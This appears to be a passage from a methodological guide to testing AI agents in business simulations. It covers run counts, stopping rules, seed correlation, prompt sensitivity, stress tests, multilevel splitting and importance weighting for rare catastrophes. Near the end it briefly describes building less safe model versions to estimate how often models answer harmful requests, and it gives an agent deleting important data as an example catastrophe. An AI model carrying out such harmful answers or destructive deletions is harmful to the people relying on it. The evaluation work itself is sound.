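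A tester who plans to stop at the k-th catastrophe, with k at least 2, can correct the resulting bias by estimating the rate as (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of runs it took. This estimate is right on average. If the third bankruptcy comes on run 28, the estimate is 2/27, or 7.4%, compared with an uncorrected 3/28, or 10.7%. At a true rate of 10%, reaching the third bankruptcy takes 30 runs on average, but any one test can take many more.

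Adding runs after a disappointing result causes the opposite error. Suppose a buyer wants 95% confidence that the bankruptcy rate is below 10%. Seeing no bankruptcies in 29 runs meets this standard, as does seeing at most one in 46 or at most two in 61. A system with a true rate of 10% has just under a 5% chance of passing each of these tests on its own. But if a tester starts with 29 runs, extends to 46 if there was a bankruptcy, and extends again to 61 if there were two, that system's chance of passing rises to 9%. Further extensions would raise it more.

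*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy called a *confidence sequence*. It produces a new interval after each result, and there is a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. The tester can therefore look at the results at any time and stop for any reason. However, each interval is wider than an ordinary one from the same number of runs.

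Another kind of rule stops testing once the estimate is precise enough. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes a program from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for ordinary tests with many questions. In nine validation tests of about 2,000 planned trials each, the program would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

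Pilditch warns that early stopping can miss rare events. Under a simple Bayesian model, about 80 runs without a catastrophe narrow a 97% interval for the catastrophe rate to less than five percentage points. A system with a catastrophe rate of 1% has a 44% chance of completing that many runs without one. The program includes a safeguard that multiplies the width of the interval by five when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Pilditch designed it to catch rare successes, such as a model that manages a dangerous task once in a hundred attempts. If a tester records survival as success, a shop that looks safe scores near 100% and the safeguard never switches on, so the tester has to record the catastrophe as the "success" for the safeguard to help.

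*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) takes the more cautious approach of choosing every task and run before any outcome is known. Its method divides a fixed number of runs among many tasks. With 1,100 outputs, the method gave narrower intervals than uniform sampling in 15 of 16 cases, and the median reduction was 31%. A simulation with only one world has no tasks to divide runs among, but the principle of deciding first still applies. Fixing the number of runs is also better than fixing the budget, because a shop that goes bankrupt in January costs less to simulate than one that survives until December. A fixed budget therefore pays for more runs when more of them fail.

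### What 5, 30 and 300 runs buy

The obvious objection to all these numbers is cost. This is the budget for one model in one simulated world, at Andon Labs' September 2026 prices for Vending-Bench 2:

| | 5 runs | 30 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with GPT-6 Sol | $520 | $3,120 | $31,200 |
| Cost with GPT-6 Astra | $4,050 | $24,300 | $243,000 |
| Chance of seeing a catastrophe with a 10% rate | 41% | 96% | over 99.9% |
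| Chance of seeing a catastrophe with a 1% rate | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| Upper bound if no run fails | 45% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 95% interval if one run in ten fails | – | 2% to 27% | 7% to 14% |

Five runs are enough to roughly rank models that are far apart, and they will probably expose a system that fails in a third of its runs. Thirty runs are a reasonable minimum for calling a system safe from common catastrophes, although they leave the actual rate very uncertain. With 300 runs, a tester can estimate a rate of 10% fairly well, compare it with a rival's 2%, and expect to see a catastrophe that happens in 1% of runs. At a rate of 0.1%, the 2,995 runs needed would cost $2.4 million with GPT-6 Astra, so plain repetition is no longer sensible.

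Time is easier to save than money because the runs can be done in parallel. At the speed of the first Vending-Bench, 300 runs would take two to four months one after another, but two to four days if done 30 at a time.

Testers can also spend the same number of runs on fewer models. E-Commerce Bench ran 18 models five times each, and the same 90 runs would have been enough to run three models 30 times each. Testing all 18 is more useful for drawing up a shortlist, but someone about to put a model in charge of a real business would learn more from 30 runs of each of the three on that list. A tester can do both, first choosing three models from the 18 and then running each of them 30 times, as long as those 30 runs are all new. Including the first five would make the estimates too favourable, because the three models were chosen partly through good luck in those runs.

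The number of runs a tester can afford also depends on the model. In YC-Bench, GLM-5 finished with an average of $1.21 million and Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million, but GLM-5 cost one eleventh as much to run. For the price of five Opus runs, a tester could do 55 runs of GLM-5. If none of the runs ended in bankruptcy, the upper bound on the bankruptcy rate would be 5.3% for GLM-5 and 45% for Opus.

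Whether the larger test is worth the money depends on how many people will rely on it. Suppose a bankruptcy costs a shop's owner $10,000. For a company with a thousand shops, each percentage point added to the bankruptcy rate costs $100,000 a year, so 30 runs with GPT-6 Astra would pay for themselves if they helped the company avoid a model that is even one point worse. For the owner of a single shop, one point costs $100 a year, less than the $104 cost of one run with GPT-6 Sol. That owner has to rely on published tests that someone else paid for.

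## Setting up the repeated runs: what to hold fixed, what to vary and what counts as a separate run

The sample sizes in the previous section assume that the system stays the same across runs and that the runs are independent. But a provider may update its model between two runs, and a hundred runs may all contain the same simulated recession, so their outcomes would not be independent. Most precautions against these problems must be in place before the first run starts.

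### The procedure in order

1. Freeze the system and the simulator. Record the exact version of the model, its settings, the full prompt, the tools, the rules for retrying failed calls, and the simulator's code. If the provider replaces the model halfway through, the later runs belong to a different system and need a count of their own.
2. Decide which sources of chance may vary. The model's own random draws should vary as they do in normal use. The simulator's seed should vary too, unless the question is about one particular world. Save any outside data, such as web pages, and replay the same copy in every run.
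3. Write down the catastrophe threshold, the number of runs and the grounds for excluding a run, and give someone else a dated copy.
4. Do a few trial runs to find faults in the software. Discard their results, and start the count again after every repair.
5. Start every run from the same state, with the agent's notes and memory empty.
6. Complete all the planned runs. If the test compares two models, alternate between them, so that a bad week on the servers affects both.
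7. Keep every log, including those of crashed runs and failed calls.

Step 5 is easy to overlook because many agents save notes for later use. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent with a lasting memory becomes a different test object from one week to the next, even if nobody has announced a change. If a simulated shopkeeper remembers from run 1 which suppliers cheat, run 2 tests a better-informed shopkeeper. If testers want to know what an agent learns over several years, the whole series of years counts as one run.

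### Crashed runs and failed calls

Some runs stop early because the software crashes. Dropping them lowers the measured catastrophe rate if troubled runs crash more often than others. That is plausible, since an agent in difficulty may send more messages and trigger more errors. Suppose ten of 100 simulated shops are heading for bankruptcy, and the software crashes in five of those ten and in five of the other 90. The 90 finished runs then include five bankruptcies, a rate of 5.6% instead of 10%. Replacing the crashed runs with new ones doesn't help, because the new ones tend to crash in the same pattern. A tester who counts the crashed runs as unknown outcomes can say that between 5% and 15% of the 100 shops would have failed.

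It is better to avoid losing runs. If the software saves the complete state every evening, including the agent's memory, the tester can resume a crashed run from the last saved day with the same debts and empty shelves.

Whether a failure belongs in the results depends mainly on whether it would also happen in normal use:

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The provider's server refuses a call or sends nothing | Try again, then resume from the last saved state |
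| The simulator crashes | Resume from the last saved state, or report the run as lost |
| The model writes an invalid command | Handle it as the software would in normal use, and keep the run |
| The model reaches a limit on steps or tokens | Count it as an outcome, in a category of its own |

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* makes a similar distinction between failed attempts and missing ones. The researchers scored an attempt as zero if the program ran out of time or the reply contained no usable code. Five requests to one model on one problem returned nothing, so they removed that problem for all 16 models, leaving each with the same 99 problems.

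Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, were more lenient. They gave seven models 100 programming tasks, five times each, and excluded and repeated any run that reached the limit of 1,000 steps or the limit on output. This removed 55 runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27 of Claude Opus 5.5 and two of Grok 4.6, but none of GPT-6 Astra. Opus finished first with 67.3%, ahead of Astra with 63.7%. If Opus's 27 excluded runs had counted as zeros, spread evenly over the tasks, its score would have been about 63.9%, almost level with Astra's. Counting them as zeros is harsh because unfinished work can earn partial credit, and Opus's lead was not statistically significant anyway. But users would still notice if an agent failed to finish within 1,000 steps.

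*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) handles a similar problem more openly. It measures how repeatable an agent's score is using only genuine attempts, warns that choosing runs by their outcome can bias the result, and reports the figures with and without that selection.

Default actions need the same care. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate 40 months in a market where language models play six AI companies, their funders and a regulator. If a reply is not in the required format, the software asks again, up to three times in total, and then takes a default action, such as keeping a company's budget the same as last month's. Dave and colleagues repeated any run in which more than about 2% of the calls ended in a default action. That is sensible for a study of markets, but in a test of the model's reliability it could remove the runs that matter.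 A 2% rule would have discarded o3-mini's worst run in the original Vending-Bench because it contained roughly 1,300 unusable messages.

The saved files in the market study don't record how many calls ended in a default action, so the researchers had to read the number from the program's screen output. A log should mark every such call, because otherwise a default, such as an order of zero units in MANGO Arena, looks like a decision by the model.

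### One world, one observation

Agents in the same simulated town share its harvests, prices and rumours, and if the food runs out, they may all die together. Suppose a tester simulates ten towns with ten agents each, and every agent in one town starves while no one in the other towns dies. Counting agents gives ten deaths among 100, with an exact 95% interval of 5% to 18%. That interval is far too narrow because all ten deaths had the same cause. Counting towns gives one collapse in ten, with an interval of 0.3% to 45%.

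The run is therefore the *unit of replication*, which is what testers must repeat to get another observation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a simulated social network. Each run has 100 agents who post and reply for 15 rounds, and the 30 runs in each condition count as 30 observations.

Sometimes the unit to count is a trained program, which may produce many runs. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) compared two methods of training a program to drive a simulated car. On the hardest level, they trained ten programs with each method and let each program drive 50 times. They counted a drive as a catastrophe if its total collision cost exceeded four times the permitted budget. The catastrophe rate was 31.6% with the standard method and 19.4% with the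 new one.

If all 1,000 drives were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about 7 to 18 points. But whatever a program learned badly affects all 50 of its drives, so Tetteh and Fleming based their interval on the variation between the trained programs. That interval runs from 3 to 22 points. They also compared two sets of programs trained separately with the same configuration, and the catastrophe rates on the hardest level differed by 8.2 points.

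Someone who wants to know whether a training method produces safe models has to train a new model for each run, but someone testing a finished language model can reuse it, because the question is about that one model.

### Runs that share a seed

Two runs with the same seed have the same simulated events, so their results tend to be alike. The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the share of the total variance in results that lies between seeds. It ranges from 0, when the seed makes no difference, to 1, when all runs with the same seed end the same way.

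Suppose a test uses n seeds with m runs each, and a single run has variance V. Of this, ρV comes from the seed and (1 − ρ)V from everything else. The average over all runs contains n independent draws of the seed's part and nm independent draws of the rest, so its variance is

ρV/n + (1 − ρ)V/(nm) = V/(nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Without the bracket, this would be the variance for nm independent runs. The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which shared seeds increase the variance. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which repeats edits of the same files, turns it into an effective number of observations:

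nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With ten seeds, ten runs per seed and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so 100 runs are worth about 27. Other ways of dividing up 100 runs give these numbers for the same ρ:

| Seeds | Runs per seed | Worth in independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 77 |
| 20 | 5 | 45 |
| 10 | 10 | 27 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.3 |

If none of the 100 runs with ten seeds ended in bankruptcy, the upper bound on the bankruptcy rate would be roughly 10% instead of 3%.

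No matter how many runs use a single seed, together they can't give more information than 1/ρ independent runs, where ρ is the correlation between their results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same limit when language models rated an item repeatedly. The ratings were so highly correlated (0.50 to 0.93) that ten of them gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

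All this applies to a rate across many possible worlds. If the question is about one fixed world, 100 runs with its seed are 100 independent observations. All runs of E-Commerce Bench shared one seed, so its bankruptcy rates describe one particular year. A formula that ignores this distinction can give an interval that is too narrow or too wide. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, each model attempted each of the 99 problems five times with a given prompt. Treating those 495 attempts as independent gave an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for those 99.

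ρ also depends on which outcome is measured. In MANGO Arena's supply-chain games, the figures for GPT-6 Luna give a ρ of about 0.86 for the Retailer's order swings and about zero for the Factory's, although these estimates are rough because they come from only three seeds with two runs each. A tester interested in bankruptcies should estimate ρ from bankruptcies, not from average profits.

A high ρ can be desirable in other studies. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* groups runs by the system being compared instead of by seed, and uses the same ratio to measure the reliability of a single run, as in Business Arena.

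### Fifty runs with ten histories

The market simulated by Dave and colleagues contains random incidents, such as security breaches, that drive customers away. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points in a single month. The researchers ran the market under five policies for keeping benchmark questions secret, using the same ten seeds for each. Runs with the same seed had the same early incidents under every policy, so the 50 runs contained only ten different sets of early incidents.

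One company, Orion Labs, ended with between 7% and 81% of the market across the 50 runs, and led in 37 of them. Much of the difference depended on when its first critical incident occurred. In all five runs with seed 45, the incident came in month 7, before the company was large, and its final share was between 7% and 44%. In the eight runs where the first incident came in month 20 or later, the company had already reached 61% to 77%, and it finished with 32% to 73%.

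Treating the 50 runs as separate histories would count the disaster in month 7 five times. Dave and colleagues say that the ranges describe these runs and don't estimate frequencies. The five runs with seed 45 still ended up to 37 points apart, because of the different secrecy policies, the models' random choices or both.

### When shared seeds help

For a comparison between two systems, shared seeds can be an advantage. If models A and B both run a shop through the same rainy spring, the rain affects both results and largely cancels out in the difference. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over n shared seeds, which in terms of the two standard deviations is

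(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂) / n,

where r is the correlation between the two systems' results on the same seed. With separate seeds, the term with r disappears. Suppose two shops both have a standard deviation of $3,000 and each runs on 30 seeds. The standard error of the difference is $775 with separate seeds. With shared seeds, it falls to $648 if r is 0.3 and to $245 if r is 0.9. If r is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise.

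Sharma tested this in a simulated economy of 100 households, in which a government learns a tax policy either with or without a universal basic income. The correlations across 22 seeds were between 0.68 and 0.99. When the government aimed for both growth and equality, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by an estimated 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a paired interval of 0.027 to 0.052. Analysing the same 44 runs without the pairing gave an interval from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018, which would have left even the direction of the effect uncertain.

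In Sharma's economy, the seed fixes all the randomness, including the learning agents' random choices. Testers of hosted language models seldom have that much control. Dave and colleagues note that their shared seeds fix the incidents but not the models' replies, which limits the benefit of sharing them. When they removed the random incidents, Orion Labs finished with a larger market share than in the matched run in all four comparisons. Removing other parts, such as the regulator or the media, had effects that were small or changed direction, sometimes between repeated runs with the same seed.

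Misaligned random numbers are another obstacle. If a simulated shop serves fewer customers, the random numbers used for later events may shift, which can change the weather too. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, developed a way to keep the numbers aligned in disease simulations. For some uses, this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision by more than a factor of ten.

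Gains of that size are not possible for rare catastrophes. Suppose model A goes bankrupt on 10% of seeds and model B on 2%. In the best case for pairing, A also goes bankrupt on every seed where B does. The variance of the difference still falls by only a third, from 0.1096/n to 0.0736/n, because B survives on most of the seeds where A goes bankrupt.

A good default is to run each model once on each of the same 30 seeds. This gives each model 30 separate worlds for estimating its catastrophe rate, and the models can still be compared seed by seed. A second run on some of the seeds gives a rough estimate of ρ. The seeds should also be ones that weren't used during development, because a prompt that developers adjusted while watching the agent on seeds 1 to 10 may suit those ten worlds better than others.

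### The same instructions in another format

Exact repeats measure how much the outcome depends on chance when the prompt and the rules stay the same. They don't show what would have happened with a different, equally sensible prompt.

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets none. Two copies of the same model played ten rounds. The prompt described each player as strategic and set on the highest payoff, using plain prose, a bulleted list or a table.

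Copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% of the time with the list. Each figure comes from 30 runs. A tester who had used only the prose version could have added 300 more runs and got a more precise estimate, but would still not have discovered how rarely the copies cooperated with the list.

The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Largest gap between two formats, in points | Extra effect of playing a copy of itself, in points |
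|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | +48.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | +28.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 7.7 | −8.8 |

The last column compares the effect of switching from prose to the list when a model plays against simple programs and when it plays against a copy of itself. Against four simple programs, such as one that always cooperates, the switch changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points. Against a copy of itself, the change was 48.1 points larger. For DeepSeek's model, the change was smaller against a copy of itself. We therefore can't reliably use tests of a single agent to predict how sensitive a whole simulated society will be.

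A model's sensitivity in one simulation doesn't carry over to another either. In the simulated social network, changing the agents' descriptions from a list to prose had a large effect on how strongly GPT-5.2's agents kept to others who shared their views. The change had almost no effect on this measure for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was the most sensitive model in the game.

The two papers by this group also disagree on some details, even for the same model. In the earlier one, showing GPT-5.2's agents ten posts instead of five made them keep more to like-minded agents, and changing how often agents became active had no significant effect. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the number of posts had almost no effect, but the activity rate had a clear effect. The papers describe the agents' choices slightly differently, so a small change in the set-up may explain the disagreement,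 though chance could also have contributed.

Nobody can test every wording, memory format and network with 30 runs each, so Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. A study that recommends a policy needs much more than one that only looks for ideas. They suggest varying the choices most likely to affect the claim, trying several alternatives for each, using more than one family of models, and stating which choices the study didn't test.

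This approach is also reasonable for catastrophes. A tester with 60 runs could spend 30 on the intended prompt and six on each of five rewordings. Six runs are too few to measure a failure rate, but if a rewording makes the shop fail half the time, six runs have a 98% chance of including at least one failure. The tester should keep the results for each wording separate, because a single rate for all 60 runs would describe a mixture of prompts that no user has.

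### More runs or more scenarios

Testers can also spend their budget on new scenarios, such as a shop in another town or with other suppliers. The variance formula from the first section, (B + W/R)/N, covers this choice if N is the number of scenarios and R the number of runs in each. Suppose the standard deviation is $1,500 between scenarios (√B) and $3,000 between runs of the same scenario (√W). Sixty runs then give these results:

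| Scenarios | Runs in each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | $433 |
| 12 | 5 | $581 |
| 1 | 60 | $1,549 |

If scenarios cost nothing to make, one run in each is best for the average. If they are expensive, repeating runs is worthwhile. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* derives the number of runs per scenario that gives the most precise average for a given budget:

R = √[(W/B) × (cost of a new scenario / cost of a run)].

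In the example, W/B is 4. If writing and checking a new scenario takes as many resources as 25 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is √(4 × 25) = 10.

Repetition helps far less with ordinary coding tests. Unlimited repeats would divide the variance of the score by at most 1 + W/B. For the median model in that study, this factor was 1.34, which would narrow the interval by only 14%. The gain is small because models got the same result on all five attempts for about 80% of the problems, leaving little random variation to average out.

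ExpertCrowd-SWE gave a similar result. Vrdoljak and colleagues calculated how much each model's average score would vary with a different set of 100 tasks and with reruns of the same tasks. The intervals were ±3.3 to ±5.5 points for the choice of tasks and only ±0.4 to ±1.9 points for reruns. For an average score on many tasks, it is therefore usually better to add tasks before adding runs.

The same conclusion need not apply to a single long simulation. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable average of any model, even though it was the least consistent on individual tasks, with a typical standard deviation of 16.9 points. Averaging over 100 tasks with five runs each reduces that spread to a standard error of 16.9/√500, or about 0.8 points. This implies an interval of about ±1.5, so the published ±0.4 was probably narrow by chance. A simulated year has no other tasks to average with, so nothing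 reduces the spread in a single run's result.

You also can't infer much about the tail from a stable average. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, but in all five runs on only nine of them. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which repeated its engineering tasks three times with one agent, states that its intervals don't predict the outcome of a new complete run.

For finding a catastrophe, the best division depends on where the catastrophes are. Here are the chances of seeing at least one in 30 runs, if the overall rate is 10%:

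| Where the risk lies | 1 scenario, 30 runs | 6 scenarios, 5 runs each | 30 scenarios, 1 run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every scenario | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 20% in half of them, 0% in the rest | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| 100% in one out of ten, 0% in the rest | 10% | 47% | 96% |

Spreading the same number of runs over more scenarios never lowers the chance of seeing a catastrophe, provided the scenarios are a random sample of those that matter. If thirty runs in one town produce no catastrophe, the town may just have been an easy one.

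Repeating the same scenario becomes useful again once a catastrophe has occurred in it. If a shop goes bankrupt in one of 30 towns, ten more runs in that town will help show whether the bankruptcy was a rare accident or the agent nearly always fails there. Testers should report these extra runs separately and leave them out of the overall catastrophe rate, because they chose the town for its bad result.

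## Searching for catastrophes too rare for plain repetition

Plain repetition is impractical for a catastrophe that happens in one run out of 10,000. By the detection formula, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 29,956 full runs, which would cost $3.1 million with GPT-6 Sol and $24.3 million with GPT-6 Astra at Andon Labs' prices for Vending-Bench 2. A rate this low can still matter, because a company with a thousand shops should expect one such catastrophe every ten years, and a developer whose model runs a million shops should expect a hundred a year.

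Testers can look for these catastrophes by making the problems that could lead to them more common in the simulation. They can also calculate the probability of a rare event from events that are common enough to observe.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

In the classic study of this problem, *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. In the United States, about 1.09 people die in road accidents for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the study. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour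 would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

Answering some questions would take hundreds of billions of miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence of safety.

The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same during those years. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, points out this assumption while defending the RAND researchers' conclusion. A test of a language model that took years would give results for a model that its developer had long since replaced.

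### Stress tests

In a stress test, testers deliberately put the agent in trouble. They can add a shock, such as the factory fire in MANGO Arena, or start the run from a bad state, such as a shop with a full warehouse and little cash. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list other options: contradictory goals, withheld information, tools that sometimes fail, tight deadlines, and a malfunctioning agent among healthy ones.

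Reid and colleagues argue that stress tests suit tail risks better than many runs under normal conditions. Unlikely failures may not appear in any of the normal runs, and several agents can interact in too many ways for anyone to wait for a particular failure to happen by itself.

Forcing a rare event to happen in every run is a sound way to find failures. Suppose a shop's main supplier goes out of business in one run out of 500, and the shop goes bankrupt in 5% of those runs. Bankruptcy from this cause then occurs in one run out of 10,000. If the testers make the supplier fail in every run, they need only 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a bankruptcy, instead of almost 30,000.

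The 5% is not the natural rate, however. To get that, testers need to know how common the stress is:

catastrophe rate = P(stress) × rate with the stress + (1 − P(stress)) × rate without it.

In the example, the simulator's rules make the supplier fail in one run out of 500, so the first part of the sum is 0.002 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000. The second part, bankruptcy from any other cause, is still unknown because the stress test doesn't measure it. If the testers have also done 30 ordinary runs without a bankruptcy, the rate without the stress could be as high as 9.5%.

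For many stresses, testers can't estimate how often the stress will occur. Nobody knows, for example, how often a manager will give an agent contradictory orders. Testers can then report only how the system copes when the stress happens, which is still useful for comparing models. If one model fails in 40% of stressed runs and another in 10%, about 30 runs of each are enough to tell them apart, but the model that fails less often under stress may not be the safer one under normal conditions.

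When testers start an agent in a bad state, it is safer to take that state from an actual run, with the agent's full history, than to write it by hand. In the original Vending-Bench, the models' own mistaken beliefs about deliveries caused many of the collapses. A handwritten state gives the agent the empty machine and the low balance but not the hundreds of messages in which it developed such beliefs, so it may recover more easily than it would have in a real decline.

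Reid and colleagues also suggest a *safety factor* to allow for the gap between a simulation and the real world. Testers multiply the failure rate they observed by this factor, which is larger the less they trust the simulation. If they saw no failures, the observed rate is zero and multiplying it has no effect, so they should multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead. The size of the factor is still a matter of judgement.

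### Multilevel splitting

The probability of a bad state is usually unknown because the agent's own decisions lead to it. *Multilevel splitting* is a way to measure it. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which cites a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris for the method, describes it as replacing one difficult rare-event problem with a sequence of easier ones. For a simulated shop that starts with $500, it could work like this:

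1. Define warning levels that every run must pass on its way to the catastrophe. Here, level 1 is a net worth below $300, and level 2 is a net worth below $100. The catastrophe is bankruptcy.
2. Start 200 ordinary runs. When a run reaches level 1, save its complete state and stop it. Suppose ten runs get there, which is a share of 0.05.
3. Start 200 part-runs from the ten saved states, twenty from each. Save the state of every part-run that reaches level 2. Suppose ten do, again a share of 0.05.
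4. Start 200 part-runs from the new saved states and continue each to bankruptcy or the end of the year. Suppose eight go bankrupt, a share of 0.04.
5. Multiply the shares.

The estimate is

P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(bankruptcy, given level 2) = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 1 in 10,000.

The three stages took 600 runs, most of them shorter than a year, which would cost at most $62,400 with GPT-6 Sol. If all the runs were independent, the square of the relative error would be about the sum of (1 − p)/(np) over the three stages, where p is the share for each stage and n is the 200 runs in it. This gives 0.095 + 0.095 + 0.12 = 0.31, or a relative standard error of 56%. Plain repetition would need about 32,000 full runs for the same precision.

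The true error is larger, because twenty copies of one saved state start with the same debts and unsold stock. If the saved state accounts for a tenth of the variance in what happens next, the design effect at the later stages is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the relative error rises to about 85%. Testers can check this by repeating the whole procedure several times from the start and comparing the estimates.

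### Saving a shop halfway through the year

Multilevel splitting requires a simulation that testers can stop and restart from exactly the same state. They have to save the simulated world, including orders in transit and unanswered e-mails, along with the agent's notes and full context. If other language models play the suppliers, testers have to save their histories too. A language model usually works only from the text the software sends with each call, so restoring that text restores the model. If the provider keeps some of the model's reasoning on its own servers, testers also need a way to restore that. They can't rewind a live website, or a town that runs on actual New York time, as Emergence World does.

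The copies also need new random draws after the restart. If they reuse the old seed, they all get the same weather and customers, and the estimate is based on only a few of the possible futures.

### When the levels mislead

Good warning levels track how close a run is to catastrophe. In E-Commerce Bench, a level based on the bank balance would save the state of many healthy shops that had just paid for stock, and most of the copies made from them would recover. The estimate of the catastrophe's probability would still be right on average, but much less precise.

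In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters. Their method is closely related to splitting, but they applied it to single answers. The program pauses a batch of half-written texts at several points, sorts them into groups and gives each group about the same number of copies. Each copy carries a share of its group's probability, which keeps the estimate right on average however the program sorts the texts.

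In one test, the rare event was a toxic story from a small model, with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. Each estimate used 14,336 samples. With that many samples, plain sampling would find no toxic story 84% of the time. Random sorting was worse, giving an estimate of zero in 91% of the tests. Sorting unfinished stories by their toxicity so far needed about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision, because a story's opening words are a poor guide to its end. The best version sorted by the model's internal activity early in the story and by toxicity later, and it needed slightly less than half as many samples as plain sampling. This saving is much smaller than the fiftyfold one in the shop example, where the levels were ideal by construction.

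The program can set the warning levels as it runs, so testers don't have to choose them in advance. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) had the program set each level from the scores of the current batch, discard the copies below it and duplicate the rest. They used this to estimate how often small models choose a particular next word, at probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Some rival methods often returned zero, and another tended to overestimate. The best method depended on whether underestimates were counted as worse than overestimates. Underestimating the chance of a catastrophe is usually worse, so a method that errs on the high side may be preferable.

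Some catastrophes have no obvious warning levels. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes important data. Testers can tell whether the deletion happened, but there may be no natural measure of how close the agent came to it. The ideal measure would be the probability that the deletion will still happen, but at the start of a run, that probability is what the testers are trying to estimate. Yang and colleagues suggest guiding the search by a necessary step, such as issuing a delete command, even though many runs that take this step do no harm.

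A sudden failure can also make an estimate look much more reliable than it is. Suppose that in 3 runs out of 10,000, a healthy shop goes bankrupt by paying its entire balance to a fraudulent supplier. Slow declines bankrupt the shop in another 1 run out of 10,000, so the true bankruptcy rate is 4 in 10,000. There is only a 6% chance that any of the 200 full runs at the start includes such a payment. In the other 94% of tests, the estimate is around 1 in 10,000, and repeating the test a few times will probably give similar numbers. If one of the 200 runs does include the payment, the estimate jumps to about 50 in 10,000. The average over many tests is correct, but hardly any single test comes close to it. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), a paper on testing systems such as self-driving cars, warns that some rare-event methods can produce dangerous underestimates that no diagnostic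 detects.

### Importance weighting

*Importance weighting* makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Testers sample from an altered system that fails more often, and count each result with the weight

probability under the original system / probability under the altered system.

The simplest thing to alter is the simulator. In the earlier example, the supplier fails in one run out of 500. The testers can raise this to one run in two. To correct for the change, they count each bankruptcy in a run where the supplier failed as 0.002/0.5 = 0.004 of a bankruptcy, and each one in the other runs as 0.998/0.5, or almost 2. If 400 runs contain ten bankruptcies, all after a supplier failure, the estimated rate is 10 × 0.004/400, or 1 in 10,000. This works with any hosted model, because the testers need to know only the simulator's probabilities.

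Altering the model is harder, but Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did so for single answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They made less safe versions of five open-weight models and used them to estimate how often each original model answers a harmful request. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities around 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. The method requires access to the model's internals, which testers of most commercial models don't have.

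The gains can be larger for rarer events. Yang and colleagues estimated the probability that a given token appears in a short text, which they could also calculate precisely another way. For probabilities below 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for the training of the altered model. The longest texts in these tests had 50 tokens.

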